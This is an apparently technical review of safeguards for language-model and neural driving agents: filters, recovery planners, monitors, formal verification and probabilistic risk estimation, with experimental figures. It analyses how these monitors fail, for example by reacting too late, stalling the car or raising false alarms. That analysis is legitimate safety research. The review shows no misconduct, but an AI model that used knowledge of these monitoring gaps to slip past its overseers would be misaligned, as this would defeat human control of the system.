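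A better choice is for the car to follow the last approved trajectory briefly, checking it against the current scene, while the system asks the agent again and includes the parser's error message. DriveLM takes 1.36 seconds per decision, so two attempts take 2.72 seconds and three take 4.08. A four-second trajectory would leave time for one retry but not two. If the parser can't read the second answer either, the car should start to slow down, allowing for traffic behind. A separate emergency braking system has to keep working throughout.

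The right default for an invalid reply also depends on what the model was asked. In AutoAgent0, an invalid reply to a request for a recovery manoeuvre triggers a fallback, and the car brakes if no acceptable trajectory is available. The system can also ask a language model whether a detected obstacle is real. If that reply is malformed, the system leaves the list of obstacles unchanged, so an unreadable answer can't remove a real obstacle such as a cyclist.

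## What filtering cannot do, and what recovery planning adds

Post-hoc filtering removes bad actions but doesn't supply good ones. Even a safeguard that classifies every action correctly can therefore leave the car with nothing useful to do.

### "Never crash" and "eventually arrive"

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) showed that a monitor limited to watching a program and halting it can enforce rules of the form "never do X" but not "eventually do Y". It can prevent X by halting the program just before X happens. But a program that hasn't done Y yet might still do it later, and halting it would guarantee that it never does.

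A monitor that can only halt a car can enforce "never enter the junction on red" but not "eventually reach the station". A car that stops at the first obstacle and stays there may break no "never" rule. A deadline would make the failure detectable, but halting a late car doesn't bring it closer to the station. Schneider's result doesn't cover safeguards that can substitute other actions, but a safeguard whose only substitute is "stop" has much the same limitation.

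Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, tested this gap in a simple highway simulator. They altered a rule-based planner's commands so that the car would skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted area or run short of fuel. These faults need not cause a crash, and two established safeguards that check only for driving hazards detected none of them. Missions succeeded 40% of the time with one safeguard, 44% with the other and 44% with no safeguard.

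A monitor that compared the car's current state with the mission's rules detected 41% of the faults, but success stayed at 44% because the monitor often intervened too late. A version that predicted the consequences of each command before carrying it out raised success to 73%. That figure probably overstates how well the method works, since Tsai and Hariri injected exactly the kinds of fault it checks for.

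### A safe action has to exist

A filter can only choose among the actions that are still possible. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, express this with a quantity from control theory, the safety value:

V(z) = max_π min_t ℓ(s_t)

- z is the agent's internal picture of the situation, built from its recent observations and actions.
- π is a policy, meaning a way of choosing all later actions.
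- ℓ(s_t) is the safety margin at time t, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. It is negative if the car has failed.

The formula scores each policy by its worst future moment, and V is the highest of these scores. If V is negative, every policy leads to failure.

Suppose a lorry has broken down 26 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, and traffic fills the next lane. Braking at 4 m/s², the car needs 24 metres to stop. The agent proposes to hold its speed for another half second. A filter that checks only that half second finds no collision and accepts the action. The car is then 19 metres from the lorry and can no longer stop in time. A filter that calculates V for the situation after that half second gets about −5 metres and rejects the action while the car can still stop with about two metres to spare.

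Pandya and colleagues compared the two kinds of filter in a driving simulation. They trained a version of LlamaGuard, a published safety classifier for language models, to predict whether the next action would cause a crash, and ended the run if it predicted one. This gave the lowest failure rate of all the guardrails, because a run that has ended can't crash, but the agents reached their goal no more often than they did without the classifier. They then paired the classifier with a recovery policy that completed 81.9% of runs when it steered the whole way. The success rate still barely improved, because the classifier reacted too late for the recovery policy to work. Adding a recovery policy to an existing filter is therefore not enough if the filter detects danger only at the last moment.

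Stopping a real car, unlike ending a simulation, can also create a new danger. A car that stops just past a bend on a fast road may avoid the obstacle ahead but be hit from behind. Stopping on a level crossing may be the car's most dangerous option, because a train could hit it.

### Fewer accidents, worse driving

The version of GuardAD that forced a cautious action after every violation shows the price of relying on "stop". Zhang and colleagues scored DriveLM's answers on the VRU-Accident scenes with two judges:

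| Version | Accident rate (GPT-4o) | Accident rate (Qwen-3) | Answer score (GPT-4o) | Answer score (Qwen-3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 64.13% | 81.28% | 42.42% | 17.99% |
| Normal GuardAD | 35.61% | 32.80% | 52.21% | 42.36% |
| Forced stop or slowdown | 28.74% | 30.17% | 38.16% | 14.56% |

Both judges rated the answers worse with forced caution than with no safeguard. The safety benefit over normal GuardAD was 6.9 percentage points with GPT-4o as the judge, but only 2.6 with Qwen-3. These are scores for written answers, so they can't show whether a cautious car would get stuck.

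### The scene changes while the model answers

Any safeguard that uses a language model must also wait for the model's reply. The *AutoAgent0* study timed its three language models on the 20 saved recovery situations.

| Model | Median reply time | Distance travelled at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, run locally | 8.89 s | 123 m |
| Opus 5 | 4.69 s | 65 m |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.36 s | 61 m |

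A reply that was right for the images the model received can be wrong by the time it arrives. If a cyclist is 40 metres ahead and riding at 18 km/h, the car reaches the cyclist after 4.5 seconds, slightly before a typical reply from Opus 5 would arrive.

The car could brake while it waits for the model to reply. At 4 m/s² it would travel 24 metres and stop in 3.5 seconds, which is less time than any of these models usually takes. A slow model can therefore help a stationary car find a way around a lorry, but it can't prevent a collision that is three seconds away.

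### How AutoAgent0 finds a way out

AutoAgent0, published in October 2026, guards neural planners that contain no language model. A language model mainly comes in when all of the planner's trajectories have failed a rule check, and its job is to choose a recovery manoeuvre. Suppose the planner keeps proposing to drive into the broken-down lorry. The system then works as follows:

1. The planner, which in most tests is SparseDriveV2, proposes a set of trajectories, each four seconds long.
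2. A separate detector uses cameras, laser scanners and radar to list the objects around the car. If the detections and the laser scans keep disagreeing about an object, a language model can examine the image and recommend keeping or dropping it.
3. A rule checker scores every trajectory against this list. If at least one passes, the car follows the best of them.
4. If none passes, the language model receives front-camera images, the route instruction, the reasons for the rejection and a list of available manoeuvres. It returns up to five manoeuvres with a probability for each.
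5. Ordinary software turns the chosen manoeuvres into trajectories. To pass the lorry on the left, for example, it tries sideways shifts between 0.4 and 4 metres and different speeds. The rule checker scores these trajectories too.
6. If they all fail, the next prompt includes the reasons and leaves out that type of manoeuvre. After three unsuccessful replies, the car brakes.

During a recovery, the software keeps checking for new hazards and for lack of progress. After the manoeuvre, the planner resumes control as soon as one of its proposals passes.

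Every recovery trajectory has to pass the rule check before the car follows it, a requirement that GuardAD's equations do not place on the revised answer. The final braking is exempt because the system must still have an action available when everything else has failed.

The rule checker adapts the NAVSIM score:

score = NC × DAC × VRU × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·LK) / 12

NC, DAC, TTC and EP again stand for no collision, drivable area, time to collision and progress, but DAC now gives half credit to a trajectory that ends on the shoulder. The two new terms are VRU, which is 0 if the time to collision with a pedestrian is too short, and LK, which is 1 if the trajectory ends near the centre of a lane.

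A trajectory needs a score of at least 0.43 to pass, slightly more than 5/12, so it can fail any one of the three terms in the brackets, but not two. A plan to stand still behind the lorry makes no progress but can still pass with a score of 7/12, or 0.58, so AutoAgent0 needs a separate check for a car that isn't making progress.

### What each part contributed

The *AutoAgent0* study added the parts to SparseDriveV2 one at a time and tested them on Fail2Drive, a CARLA benchmark of paired routes. Without recovery planning, the car braked whenever no trajectory passed the filter.

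| Version | Routes completed | Collisions per route | Recovery triggers per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 63.4% | 0.445 | None |
| With rule check | 60.0% | 0.095 | Not available |
| With better scene data | 74.0% | 0.050 | 54.2 |
| With recovery planning | 83.4% | 0.145 | 20.3 |
| Same, with the simulator's true scene | 90.3% | 0.110 | 26.2 |

In closed-loop tests on 200 routes, the rule check alone prevented about 70 collisions, but the car completed seven fewer routes. Filtering fell short because many of the prevented crashes turned into stops from which the car didn't recover. Better scene data then improved safety and success because the checker missed fewer real obstacles and reacted to fewer that weren't there.

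Recovery planning added about 19 completed routes per 200, but also about 19 collisions, since a car that manoeuvres around an obstacle takes risks that a stationary car doesn't. Collisions were still about two-thirds less frequent than with the planner alone, but the version that brakes is better if only collisions matter. Whether the extra completed routes justify the extra collisions depends on how severe those collisions are, which a count per route doesn't measure.

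Most of the gain from recovery planning came from a combination that filtering lacks, in which the reasons a plan was rejected are added to the language model's prompt and the checker examines the next plan. Having more manoeuvres available didn't help by itself. When the system chose among them randomly, it completed 73.0% of routes, slightly fewer than with braking alone, and had four times as many collisions. With the language model choosing, success rose to 77.0%. It barely changed with a search for the best speed and sideways shift, or with up to three attempts using an unchanged prompt (77.3% in both cases). Adding the reasons for rejection to the prompt raised success to 83.4%.

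The strictness of the check still matters when recovery is available. The researchers varied the passing score on 34 routes:

| Passing score | Routes completed | Collisions per route | Routes that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 70.6% | 0.176 | 4 |
| 0.43 | 88.2% | 0.059 | 2 |
| 0.60 | 76.5% | 0.029 | 8 |
| 0.84 | 64.7% | 0.000 | 12 |

The strictest setting led to no collisions, and the number of timeouts equaled the number of failed routes. Smaller differences are probably noise. For example, a passing score of 0.45 is stricter than 0.43 but led to five collisions instead of two.

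The benefit also depends on the planner. AutoAgent0 raised UniAD's success rate from 32.0% to 69.0%, but BridgeDrive's only from 85.0% to 90.3%. AutoAgent0's detector comes from BridgeDrive, with added modules for pedestrians and stationary obstacles that were trained in CARLA. UniAD normally uses only cameras, so part of its improvement probably came from the added laser and radar data. BridgeDrive without any safeguard did slightly better overall than SparseDriveV2 with AutoAgent0, but on the unfamiliar routes SparseDriveV2 with AutoAgent0 was ahead, 81.0% to 75.0%.

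On NavSafe-∞, which uses photorealistic scenes, AutoAgent0 raised SparseDriveV2's success rate from 48.8% to 63.6%. The comfort score fell from 93.4 to 76.0 because reversing and swerving are rarely smooth.

### Simpler safeguards on the same routes

The *AutoAgent0* study also compared its system with simpler safeguards added to SparseDriveV2 on 160 Fail2Drive routes. One of these, predictive control, calculates acceleration, and sometimes steering, several steps ahead. An uncertainty monitor slows the car when the planner's scores don't clearly favour one trajectory. When the scene looks unusual, AESOP uses a language model to choose between driving normally and stopping in a suitable area.

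| Safeguard | Driving score | Routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 | 63.8% |
| Safe-distance braking (RSS) | 69.5 | 55.6% |
| Predictive control of speed | 67.7 | 48.8% |
| Predictive control of speed and steering | 62.7 | 56.3% |
| Uncertainty monitor | 67.6 | 46.3% |
| AESOP | 51.0 | 48.8% |
| AESOP with AutoAgent0's manoeuvres | 62.6 | 61.3% |
| AutoAgent0 | 80.7 | 83.8% |

Every simpler safeguard lowered the share of completed routes, although three of them slightly raised the driving score. In one example, predictive control braked for an obstacle and then stalled until time ran out, while AutoAgent0 passed the obstacle on the left.

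The comparison is not entirely fair to the simpler safeguards, because its scoring puts braking at a disadvantage. A safeguard could replace the planner's trajectory only if AutoAgent0's rule checker gave its proposal a higher score. A plan to stop from 30 km/h covers about nine metres, which counts as poor progress, so it scores only about 0.76. A plan to keep driving can score 1 unless the checker predicts a conflict. When animals crossed the road in one test, RSS requested braking, but the planner's trajectory scored higher and the car drove on. The mathematical proof behind RSS depends on the car actually braking. The RSS result therefore applies to a version whose braking requests could be overruled, not to RSS as its inventors defined it.

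The choice of language model made less difference than the choice of safeguards. AutoAgent0 completed 80.5% of all Fail2Drive routes with Qwen3.5-9B and 83.4% with either Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra. The version without recovery planning completed 74.0%, so Qwen, a small model that runs locally, provided about two-thirds of the improvement seen with Opus or Astra. Qwen had more collisions (0.210 per route, compared with 0.145 for Opus and 0.125 for Astra), partly because it more often described things that weren't there.

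How a model responded to its own mistakes also mattered. On the route where Qwen alternated between creeping and swerving until time ran out, Opus tried to pass on the right, failed, reversed to make room and got past on the second try. Astra misjudged how the blocking vehicle was moving, but it braked and waited, which kept the mistake harmless until Astra recognised that the vehicle wasn't going to move and drove around it.

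### The simulator waited for the model

All of the Fail2Drive results have a serious weakness, because the simulator paused whenever AutoAgent0 requested a recovery manoeuvre and stayed paused until the model replied. In the closed-loop tests with Opus 5, the median reply took 4.18 seconds, in which a real car at 50 km/h would travel 58 metres. *AutoAgent0* acknowledges that its safety gains don't demonstrate protection during such a delay.

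At 4.18 seconds each, the 60 recovery requests on the 12 test routes would add an average of about 21 seconds of waiting per route, on a benchmark where a typical route takes about 40 seconds. AESOP, by contrast, had to allow for up to one second of simulated thinking time and brake if it took longer, so the two systems were not tested under the same conditions.

The pause matters most when a pedestrian steps out or another car cuts in, and less when the car has already stopped behind a lorry. A better test would keep the simulator running, have the car brake while it waits, and check the model's answer against the scene at the time the answer arrives. AutoAgent0 might keep much of its advantage at blocked roads in such a test, but the current results don't show whether it would.

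### Learning when recovery is still possible

Pandya and colleagues train the monitor and the recovery policy together, which keeps the monitor from reacting too late. Their guardrail, ReGuard, is a Llama model with one billion parameters. It receives a text description of the car's position and the distances to obstacles and road edges. It learns to estimate the smallest future margin after each action through reinforcement learning in a simulator. ReGuard accepts the agent's proposed action if the estimate for it is positive, and otherwise substitutes its own.

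When ReGuard did all the driving, it completed 77.3% of runs. A controller with direct access to the simulator's state completed 85.2%, and GPT-5 with minimal thinking time completed 39.5%. The same ReGuard model raised the success rates of three Llama agents of different sizes without retraining.

However, its monitor allowed too many unsafe actions. It accepted 99% of the actions from which ReGuard could recover, but it also accepted 44% of those from which ReGuard couldn't, and the guardrail then failed to rescue the car. The task was also far simpler than real traffic, since the car could only steer left, steer right or go straight, and the obstacle positions came as accurate text.

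A recovery that depends on persuading the driver is weaker than one that controls the car. This is relevant to GuardAD, which corrects its agent in words. In another experiment by Pandya and colleagues, ReGuard gave written advice to a simulated human driver, played by another language model. The driver still failed in 25.4% of runs, even though its prompt contained the correct action. When the driver followed only advice that sounded urgent enough, it failed in 57.1% of runs.

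### Recovery without a language model

*ARGUS*, by Wang, Lu and colleagues, recovers much faster because it uses only conventional algorithms. (This is a different Wang from the first author of *AgentSpec*.) ARGUS monitors a neural planner for three hazards: a collision, a missed stop signal and a stall. Unlike an ordinary filter, it also takes over when the car stands still for too long.

The monitor predicts where everything will be over the next three seconds. If enough of its recent checks show a hazard, a second component, the hazard mitigator, takes control. It searches a grid map for a path around stationary obstacles and sets the speed with the intelligent driver model, a standard formula for following the vehicle ahead. The planner keeps producing trajectories in the background and regains control after a run of checks without a hazard.

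Wang and colleagues tested ARGUS with three planners on the 220 standard Bench2Drive routes, using camera-based perception:

| Planner | Routes completed | Collisions per km | Stalls per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 14.6% → 32.7% | 8.23 → 4.31 | 3.51 → 0.64 |
| UniAD | 14.1% → 39.6% | 10.66 → 4.90 | 2.30 → 0.61 |
| VAD | 17.3% → 39.1% | 10.67 → 5.16 | 3.11 → 0.92 |

Collisions and stalls both fell, which would be hard to achieve with a safeguard that only brakes. The mitigator takes about 12 milliseconds, during which a vehicle at 50 km/h travels 17 centimetres. Detecting the hazard takes about 365 milliseconds, or five metres of travel, and nearly all of that time is spent on perception.

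The headline improvement of 150.30% in driving score is misleading. It averages a 53.88% gain on Bench2Drive with a 246.72% gain on 20 long routes. On the long routes, UniAD's score rose from 0.50 to 2.11 out of 100, and no planner completed any route with or without ARGUS.

Wang and colleagues also offer a safety guarantee, but it assumes accurate perception and covers only the hazards they define. Even with the simulator's true data, about four collisions per kilometre remained. The speed formula uses a braking rate of 20 m/s², roughly twice what ordinary tyres can deliver on a dry road, so the guarantee would not hold for a real car with these settings.

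Finding a way around an obstacle depended heavily on perception. TCP and VAD passed no more overtaking tests than before with cameras, but with true scene data their success rates rose from 20% to 33% and 44%, respectively.

### Which residual failures recovery can reach

AutoAgent0 and ARGUS were tested as wrappers around planners that output trajectories, so neither test directly shows how recovery planning would affect an agent such as DriveLM. But their mechanisms suggest which of the four residual failure types it would reduce.

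Recovery planning cannot fix most predicate grounding errors. If the detector misses a cyclist, every trajectory seems safe and recovery never starts. If it detects an obstacle that isn't there, recovery starts and the car may change lanes unnecessarily. Better scene data raised AutoAgent0's success rate by 14 percentage points before recovery planning was added, and recovery planning could not have produced the same gain.

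Recovery planning doesn't resolve instruction ambiguity either, because a safe manoeuvre can still lead down the wrong road. AutoAgent0's direction check could make a fork harder to handle. The check counts a trajectory as straight if it ends within 10 degrees of straight ahead, and as a turn beyond 15 degrees. If the two branches of a Y-junction leave at 20 degrees to either side, neither matches "go straight", but a path between them does. The check by Tsai and Hariri could detect a wrong branch if the system knows which checkpoints the car has to pass, but that requires someone to have resolved the ambiguity already.

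Action parsing mismatches should become rarer during a recovery, because the language model only picks a manoeuvre from a list and the software checks the same trajectory that it sends to the controller. Normal driving doesn't get this protection unless the safeguard checks trajectories there too.

Recovery planning helps most with ego decision errors, but only those that lead to a predicted collision, a departure from the road or a stall. AutoAgent0's largest gain, 40 percentage points, was on Fail2Drive routes that required the car to change its behaviour, for example to get past a construction site. The checker would probably still accept an agent that follows another car at 15 metres and 72 km/h, because it assumes that the car in front will carry on as before. ARGUS might even make this error worse, because its settings for the intelligent driver model give a target gap of only about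 nine metres when both cars travel at that speed.

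## What formal verification can prove

Formal verification proves mathematically that a model of a system satisfies a stated property under stated assumptions. A proof can cover infinitely many situations, such as every speed and traffic pattern in the model, whereas testing covers only the situations that someone ran. The proof doesn't cover anything outside the model. Calling a driving system "verified" therefore means little without stating what was verified, which property was proved and under which assumptions.

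Engineers could try to formally verify a language-model driving agent's rule set, the monitor that applies the rules, a planned trajectory, or the whole agent. The proof generally gets harder in that order.

### A traffic rule as a state machine

Many traffic rules concern what happens over time. Temporal logic can express them with operators such as G ("always") and F[0,k] ("at some point within k steps"). Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, a system from the group behind AgentSpec, include a rule for moving off at a green light:

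G( (green ∧ clear) ⟹ F[0,k] moving )

Here "clear" means no vehicle or pedestrian ahead has priority, and ∧ means "and". Each step is a tenth of a second and k is 100, so the car has ten seconds to move.

Software can check the rule with a small state machine. The machine is idle until the light is green, the road is clear and the car is stationary. It then starts a countdown from k. Each further step without movement lowers the count by one, and movement makes the machine idle again. If the count reaches zero, the car has broken the rule. With k = 3, a short trace could look like this:

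| Step | Light | Road | Car | State of the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Red | Clear | Stationary | Idle |
| 1 | Green | Clear | Stationary | 3 steps left |
| 2 | Green | Clear | Stationary | 2 steps left |
| 3 | Green | Clear | Stationary | 1 step left |
| 4 | Green | Clear | Stationary | Violation |

Wang and colleagues define a slightly different machine, which reports a violation one step after the count reaches zero. It would therefore accept a car that moves off at step 5, although the formula's deadline is step 4. The extra step hardly matters with a ten-second limit, but another of their rules gives a car close to a red light two steps to stop, and there it adds 50% more time.

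The formula also has a flaw. Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of the car at step 2 and stays there. The countdown continues, so by step 4 the car must either break the rule or drive at the pedestrian. A safer version cancels the obligation when the situation changes (∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not"):

G( (green ∧ clear) ⟹ F[0,k] (moving ∨ ¬green ∨ ¬clear) )

### Rules that always leave an action

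A proof about the rule set should catch such conflicts, but proving ordinary consistency is not enough. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) calls a specification consistent if at least one possible behaviour satisfies it. The original green-light rule and "never drive at a pedestrian" pass this test because both hold on any trip where nobody steps into the road. A car needs a stronger guarantee that, in every situation it can get into, at least one action satisfies all the rules.

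If the rules concern only a single moment, a computer can check every case. Twenty predicates and 12 possible actions give 2²⁰ × 12, or about 12.6 million, combinations. For larger rule sets, a solver can search for a conflict without listing every combination.

Conflicts between rules are harder to find when they depend on speed and distance. *SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) describes a car approaching a junction at 7.7 m/s. One German traffic rule required it to keep enough distance to stop if the car ahead braked suddenly, and another prohibited abrupt braking without a reason. The car was already going too fast to satisfy both. The SanDRA system resolves the conflict by treating its emergency plan as a valid reason to brake.

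The two-step rule for red lights has a similar problem. A car that brakes at 4 m/s² loses only 0.8 m/s, or about 3 km/h, in 0.2 seconds. Unless the car has almost stopped, no action satisfies the rule. A check that uses only logic would miss this, so the proof also needs a model of the brakes.

### A monitor that implements its rules

Engineers can often prove that a monitor applies its rules correctly. For a temporal rule over finite traces, standard methods produce a state machine that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the rule.

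*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests such a monitor on customer-service agents for shops and airlines, with rules such as "identify the customer before opening an order". A solver checks each action while the language model is still writing it. With GPT-5, the monitor raised compliance from 83.7% to 100%, and the share of tasks completed within the rules from 66.1% to 70.6%. The agent still failed at about 29% of its tasks without breaking a rule. A car with a perfect monitor could likewise obey every written rule and still drive badly.

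The guarantee also depends on a complete record of what happens. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states this assumption for its own monitor, which cannot check anything that its event collector doesn't record. Although VIGIL uses an exact solver, it found only 95.8% of violations in labelled runs, and about one alarm in ten was false. The errors probably arose when the system translated raw logs and written instructions into logic. In a driving agent, perception and action parsing perform the corresponding translation.

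### Allowing for every movement of other cars

A trajectory check is only as reliable as its prediction of what other road users will do. AutoAgent0, for example, assumes that the car in front will keep moving as before. Reachability analysis instead calculates every position the other car could reach.

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 50 km/h, 12 metres behind a car doing 36 km/h. In the model, the front car can accelerate at up to 3 m/s² or brake at up to 8 m/s². After 1.6 seconds, it could have travelled anywhere from 6 to 20 metres. The most likely distance is 16 metres, because the driver will probably hold a steady speed.

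| Ego vehicle's action | Most likely movement, 1.6 s | All modelled movements, 1.6 s | All modelled movements, until both cars stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | Safe | Collision possible | Collision possible |
| Brake at 4 m/s² | Safe | Safe | Collision possible |
| Brake at 6 m/s² | Safe | Safe | Safe |

The second row shows the danger of a short horizon. If the front car brakes hard, the ego vehicle will be about one metre behind it after 1.6 seconds, still travelling at 27 km/h. By then, braking harder can't prevent a collision. A proof covering 1.6 seconds is therefore useful only if the ego vehicle also has a safe way to continue afterwards.

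SanDRA combines this analysis with a language model. The model receives a text description of the traffic and ranks three pairs of actions, such as "decelerate" and "follow the lane". Software translates each pair into temporal logic, where "stop" becomes FG(standstill), meaning that the car eventually stops and stays stopped. The software then calculates which positions the car can reach while carrying out the pair of actions and avoiding every position that other traffic might occupy. If no reachable positions are left at some step, the software rejects the pair and tries the next one. If all three pairs fail, the car follows a fail-safe plan calculated in parallel.

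Lin and colleagues tested SanDRA with GPT-4o in a simple highway simulator. The table shows the results for dense traffic on four lanes, with 30 runs of six seconds each. DiLu is an earlier language-model driver without formal verification.

| System | Runs without a collision | Time steps with a fail-safe action | Average distance in completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53.3% | None | 94.8 m |
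| SanDRA, most likely movements | 73.3% | 6.8% | 93.7 m |
| SanDRA, most likely movements and traffic rules | 96.7% | 25.0% | 68.4 m |
| SanDRA, all modelled movements | 100% | 7.4% | 88.6 m |
| SanDRA, all modelled movements and traffic rules | 100% | 26.9% | 70.1 m |

Considering all modelled movements prevented the remaining collisions and only slightly reduced how far the car travelled. The formal traffic rules made the car much slower. Even with them, the car satisfied every rule in only 20.9 of 30 time steps on average, partly because many runs began with the car too close to the vehicle in front.

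In SanDRA, verification took 0.033 seconds on average, while GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds to answer. Even checking all 12 combinations of actions was faster than waiting for the model. The language model therefore contributes a preference among actions, and conventional software provides the safety.

The proof has two limits. Lin and colleagues assume that the software already knows where every obstacle could be, so a cyclist the detector misses doesn't restrict the ego vehicle. They also can't calculate the ego vehicle's reachable positions exactly, so they use a slightly larger set. An empty set proves that the action is impossible, but a drivable path may not exist even if the set isn't empty. The guarantee therefore depends on the fail-safe plan, which is a specific trajectory.

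### Why nobody can verify the whole agent

To prove that an agent drives safely, engineers would need a mathematical description of every image it might receive and of the right response to each. No such description exists for "all images with a cyclist approaching". Another obstacle is that a driving model's internal numbers don't correspond to lanes, pedestrians or right of way, as *Drive the Thoughts* points out. An August 2026 survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, finds that formal verification of such systems is much less developed than benchmark testing.

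Researchers can verify much smaller networks. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, trained four networks to steer a simulated car at a constant 32 km/h. The largest has 101,888 neurons. For each of many points on the road, they took one clear and one foggy image from the same position and blended them:

x(s) = x_clear + s · (x_fog − x_clear), with s from 0 to 1

An algorithm then passes the whole range of s through the network and calculates limits that the steering cannot exceed. Ghalan and colleagues averaged the steering change along the route and accepted an average of up to 0.84 degrees. They repeated the analysis for night and low sun.

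On a highway, the verification results matched the test drives in all eight cases, although the two in clear conditions were trivial. On a main road with tighter corners, the method did not certify a network trained only in clear weather for driving in fog, and the car did leave its lane. The network's average steering change was 69% of the limit in full fog but reached 101% at a 41% fog blend.

Ghalan and colleagues take this as evidence that the method finds failures between test conditions. But the car left its lane in full fog, where the calculated change was within the limit, so the result at 41% doesn't explain the failure. The averaging may have hidden the failure, because a dangerous error to the left in one bend can cancel an error to the right in another.

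The guarantee also applies to blended images, which may not affect the network the way thinner fog would. Ghalan and colleagues first tried a standard fog formula. Its images resembled the simulator's fog fairly well, but the network responded to them far more strongly than to the simulator's fog.

Another approach accounts for how steering changes the next image. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) replaces the camera with a learned image generator, because no formula can turn a car's position into a realistic image of the road. The proof then applies to the generated images, so someone still has to show that they match what the camera would record.

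Neither attempt includes a language model or covers decisions about when to turn, yield or overtake. Computation would be a serious obstacle to verifying a model such as Qwen3.5-9B, which has about nine billion weights. Verification would also need a definition of correct driving, which is missing and which more computing power wouldn't provide.

### Estimating the risk with ProbGuard

Wang and colleagues don't try to prove anything about how an agent makes decisions. ProbGuard learns from logs how often certain situations lead to a violation. It works in four steps:

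1. Predicates reduce each moment in the logs to a state, such as "red light, car moving, vehicle close ahead".
2. The software counts how often each state follows each other state and converts the counts into probabilities. The result is a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one.
3. The software combines the chain with state machines like the one for the green light, so that a missed deadline also counts as a violation.
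4. While the system is running, ProbGuard looks up the current state and calculates the probability of ever reaching a violation. It intervenes if this probability is too high.

As an illustration, suppose a car with a safe gap completes its trip 90% of the time and gets too close to another car 10% of the time. Once too close, it restores the gap 70% of the time and crashes 30% of the time. If p is the probability of eventually crashing from the "too close" state, then

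p = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 × p

which gives p ≈ 32%. From the safe state the probability is a tenth of that, or about 3%. ProbGuard has a threshold θ for the probability of staying safe, which is about 68% when the car is too close. It would intervene there with θ = 0.7 but not with θ = 0.5.

Wang and colleagues tested the driving version on Apollo, whose planner contains no language model. They learned a separate chain for each of seven scenarios, with 30 recorded runs per scenario. The table shows how many seconds before the violation ProbGuard first warned of it.

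| Scenario and rule | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop for a yellow light | 15.84 s | 15.84 s |
| 2. Stop close to a red light | 13.41 s | 13.41 s |
| 3. Avoid a collision | 0.34 s | 23.87 s |
| 4. Stop close to a red light | 0.01 s | 15.15 s |
| 5. Stop close to a red light | 6.22 s | 21.06 s |
| 6. Avoid a collision | 12.57 s | 38.66 s |
| 7. Yield in a traffic jam | 0.77 s | 0.77 s |
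| False alarms in safe runs | 0% | 100% |

ProbGuard warned of every violation in the driving tests. The longest warnings came at θ = 0.7, but they are useless because that setting also triggered an alarm in every safe run. At θ = 0.5, the false-alarm rate was still 75%. Only θ = 0.3 seems usable, and its warnings came between almost 16 seconds and a hundredth of a second before the violation. Calculating the risk takes about a tenth of a second, so the shortest warning would come too late to use. The tests measured only warnings, so they don't show whether an intervention would have prevented the violations.

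Wang and colleagues tested interventions on a household agent that uses GPT-4o-mini. A warning added to its prompt reduced unsafe runs from 40.63% to 14.07%, while completed tasks fell from 59.38% to 47.74%.

### What the statistical guarantee covers

With enough data, ProbGuard can offer a guarantee of the form

P( |estimated risk − true risk| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the estimate has at least a 95% chance of being within ten percentage points of the true value. For driving, this requires between 185 and 1,016 recorded runs. Wang and colleagues used 30 per scenario, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the results in the table. Ten percentage points is also a wide margin for a car, because a collision risk estimated at 2% could really be 12%.

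Rare events are another problem. A car stays in the same state for more than 99.9% of steps, and some changes of state have a probability below one in 100,000. For the household agent, ProbGuard gives every physically possible change a small probability, even if it never appears in the logs. Doing the same for driving would require an impractical number of runs, so ProbGuard uses the raw counts instead. As a result, it treats a dangerous change that never occurred in the driving data as impossible.

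The guarantee also does not cover information that the predicates leave out. For example, "a cyclist is approaching" can be true whether the cyclist is 10 metres ahead or 40, so the chain treats both cases as the same state and assigns them the same average risk. More recordings would make that average more accurate but would not separate the two cases. More detailed predicates would help, but they create more states and need more data.

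### When language models write the rules

A proof can also be correct about the wrong rule. In *Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop*, Gaaloul, Ghazal and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could repair a rule that predicts when a lane-keeping system will pass a test. The original rule was wrong for 27 of 198 simulator runs. Eight versions of commercial and open language models each produced a rule with no errors on those runs.

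Experts found large differences in quality, however. They judged every condition in some of the rules to be justified, but only 20% of those in the rule from Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model's explanation received a perfect score for clarity, so a convincing explanation is poor evidence that a rule is right. The models made several kinds of error:

- One model wrapped its rule in an extra pair of brackets, which broke the required structure.
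- Some added limits without a reason, for example by changing "greater than 0" to "between 0 and 8".
- Others introduced variables that were not in the original rule.

A perfect score on the runs used to repair a rule may also just mean that the rule fits those runs. Gaaloul and colleagues explain their method with an example rule that classifies a moving car as safe if the vehicle in front is less than 5 units away. One run fails at 4.2 units and another passes at 4.0, so the method changes the limit to 4.1. The new rule fits both runs, but the car must now be even closer to the vehicle in front to count as safe.

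Ferrando argues that engineers shouldn't accept machine-written specifications without formal validation. A solver can help by generating short traces that the old and new rules classify differently. An engineer who reads "safe at 3 metres, unsafe at 6" would notice the mistake immediately. The countdown that ends one step late shows that human-written specifications need the same check.

### If the predicates are false

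The most serious objection to these proofs is that they rely on predicates that may be false. If the camera software misses a cyclist, the car could hit the cyclist even though the proof is valid.

Supporters of formal methods can reply that the assumption should be part of the specification. An assume-guarantee contract states what a component needs from its surroundings and what it promises in return. A contract for the trajectory checker could say:

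- **Assumption:** the perception software reports every cyclist within 50 metres and measures the distance to within two metres.
- **Guarantee:** the car can always stop before it reaches the cyclist.

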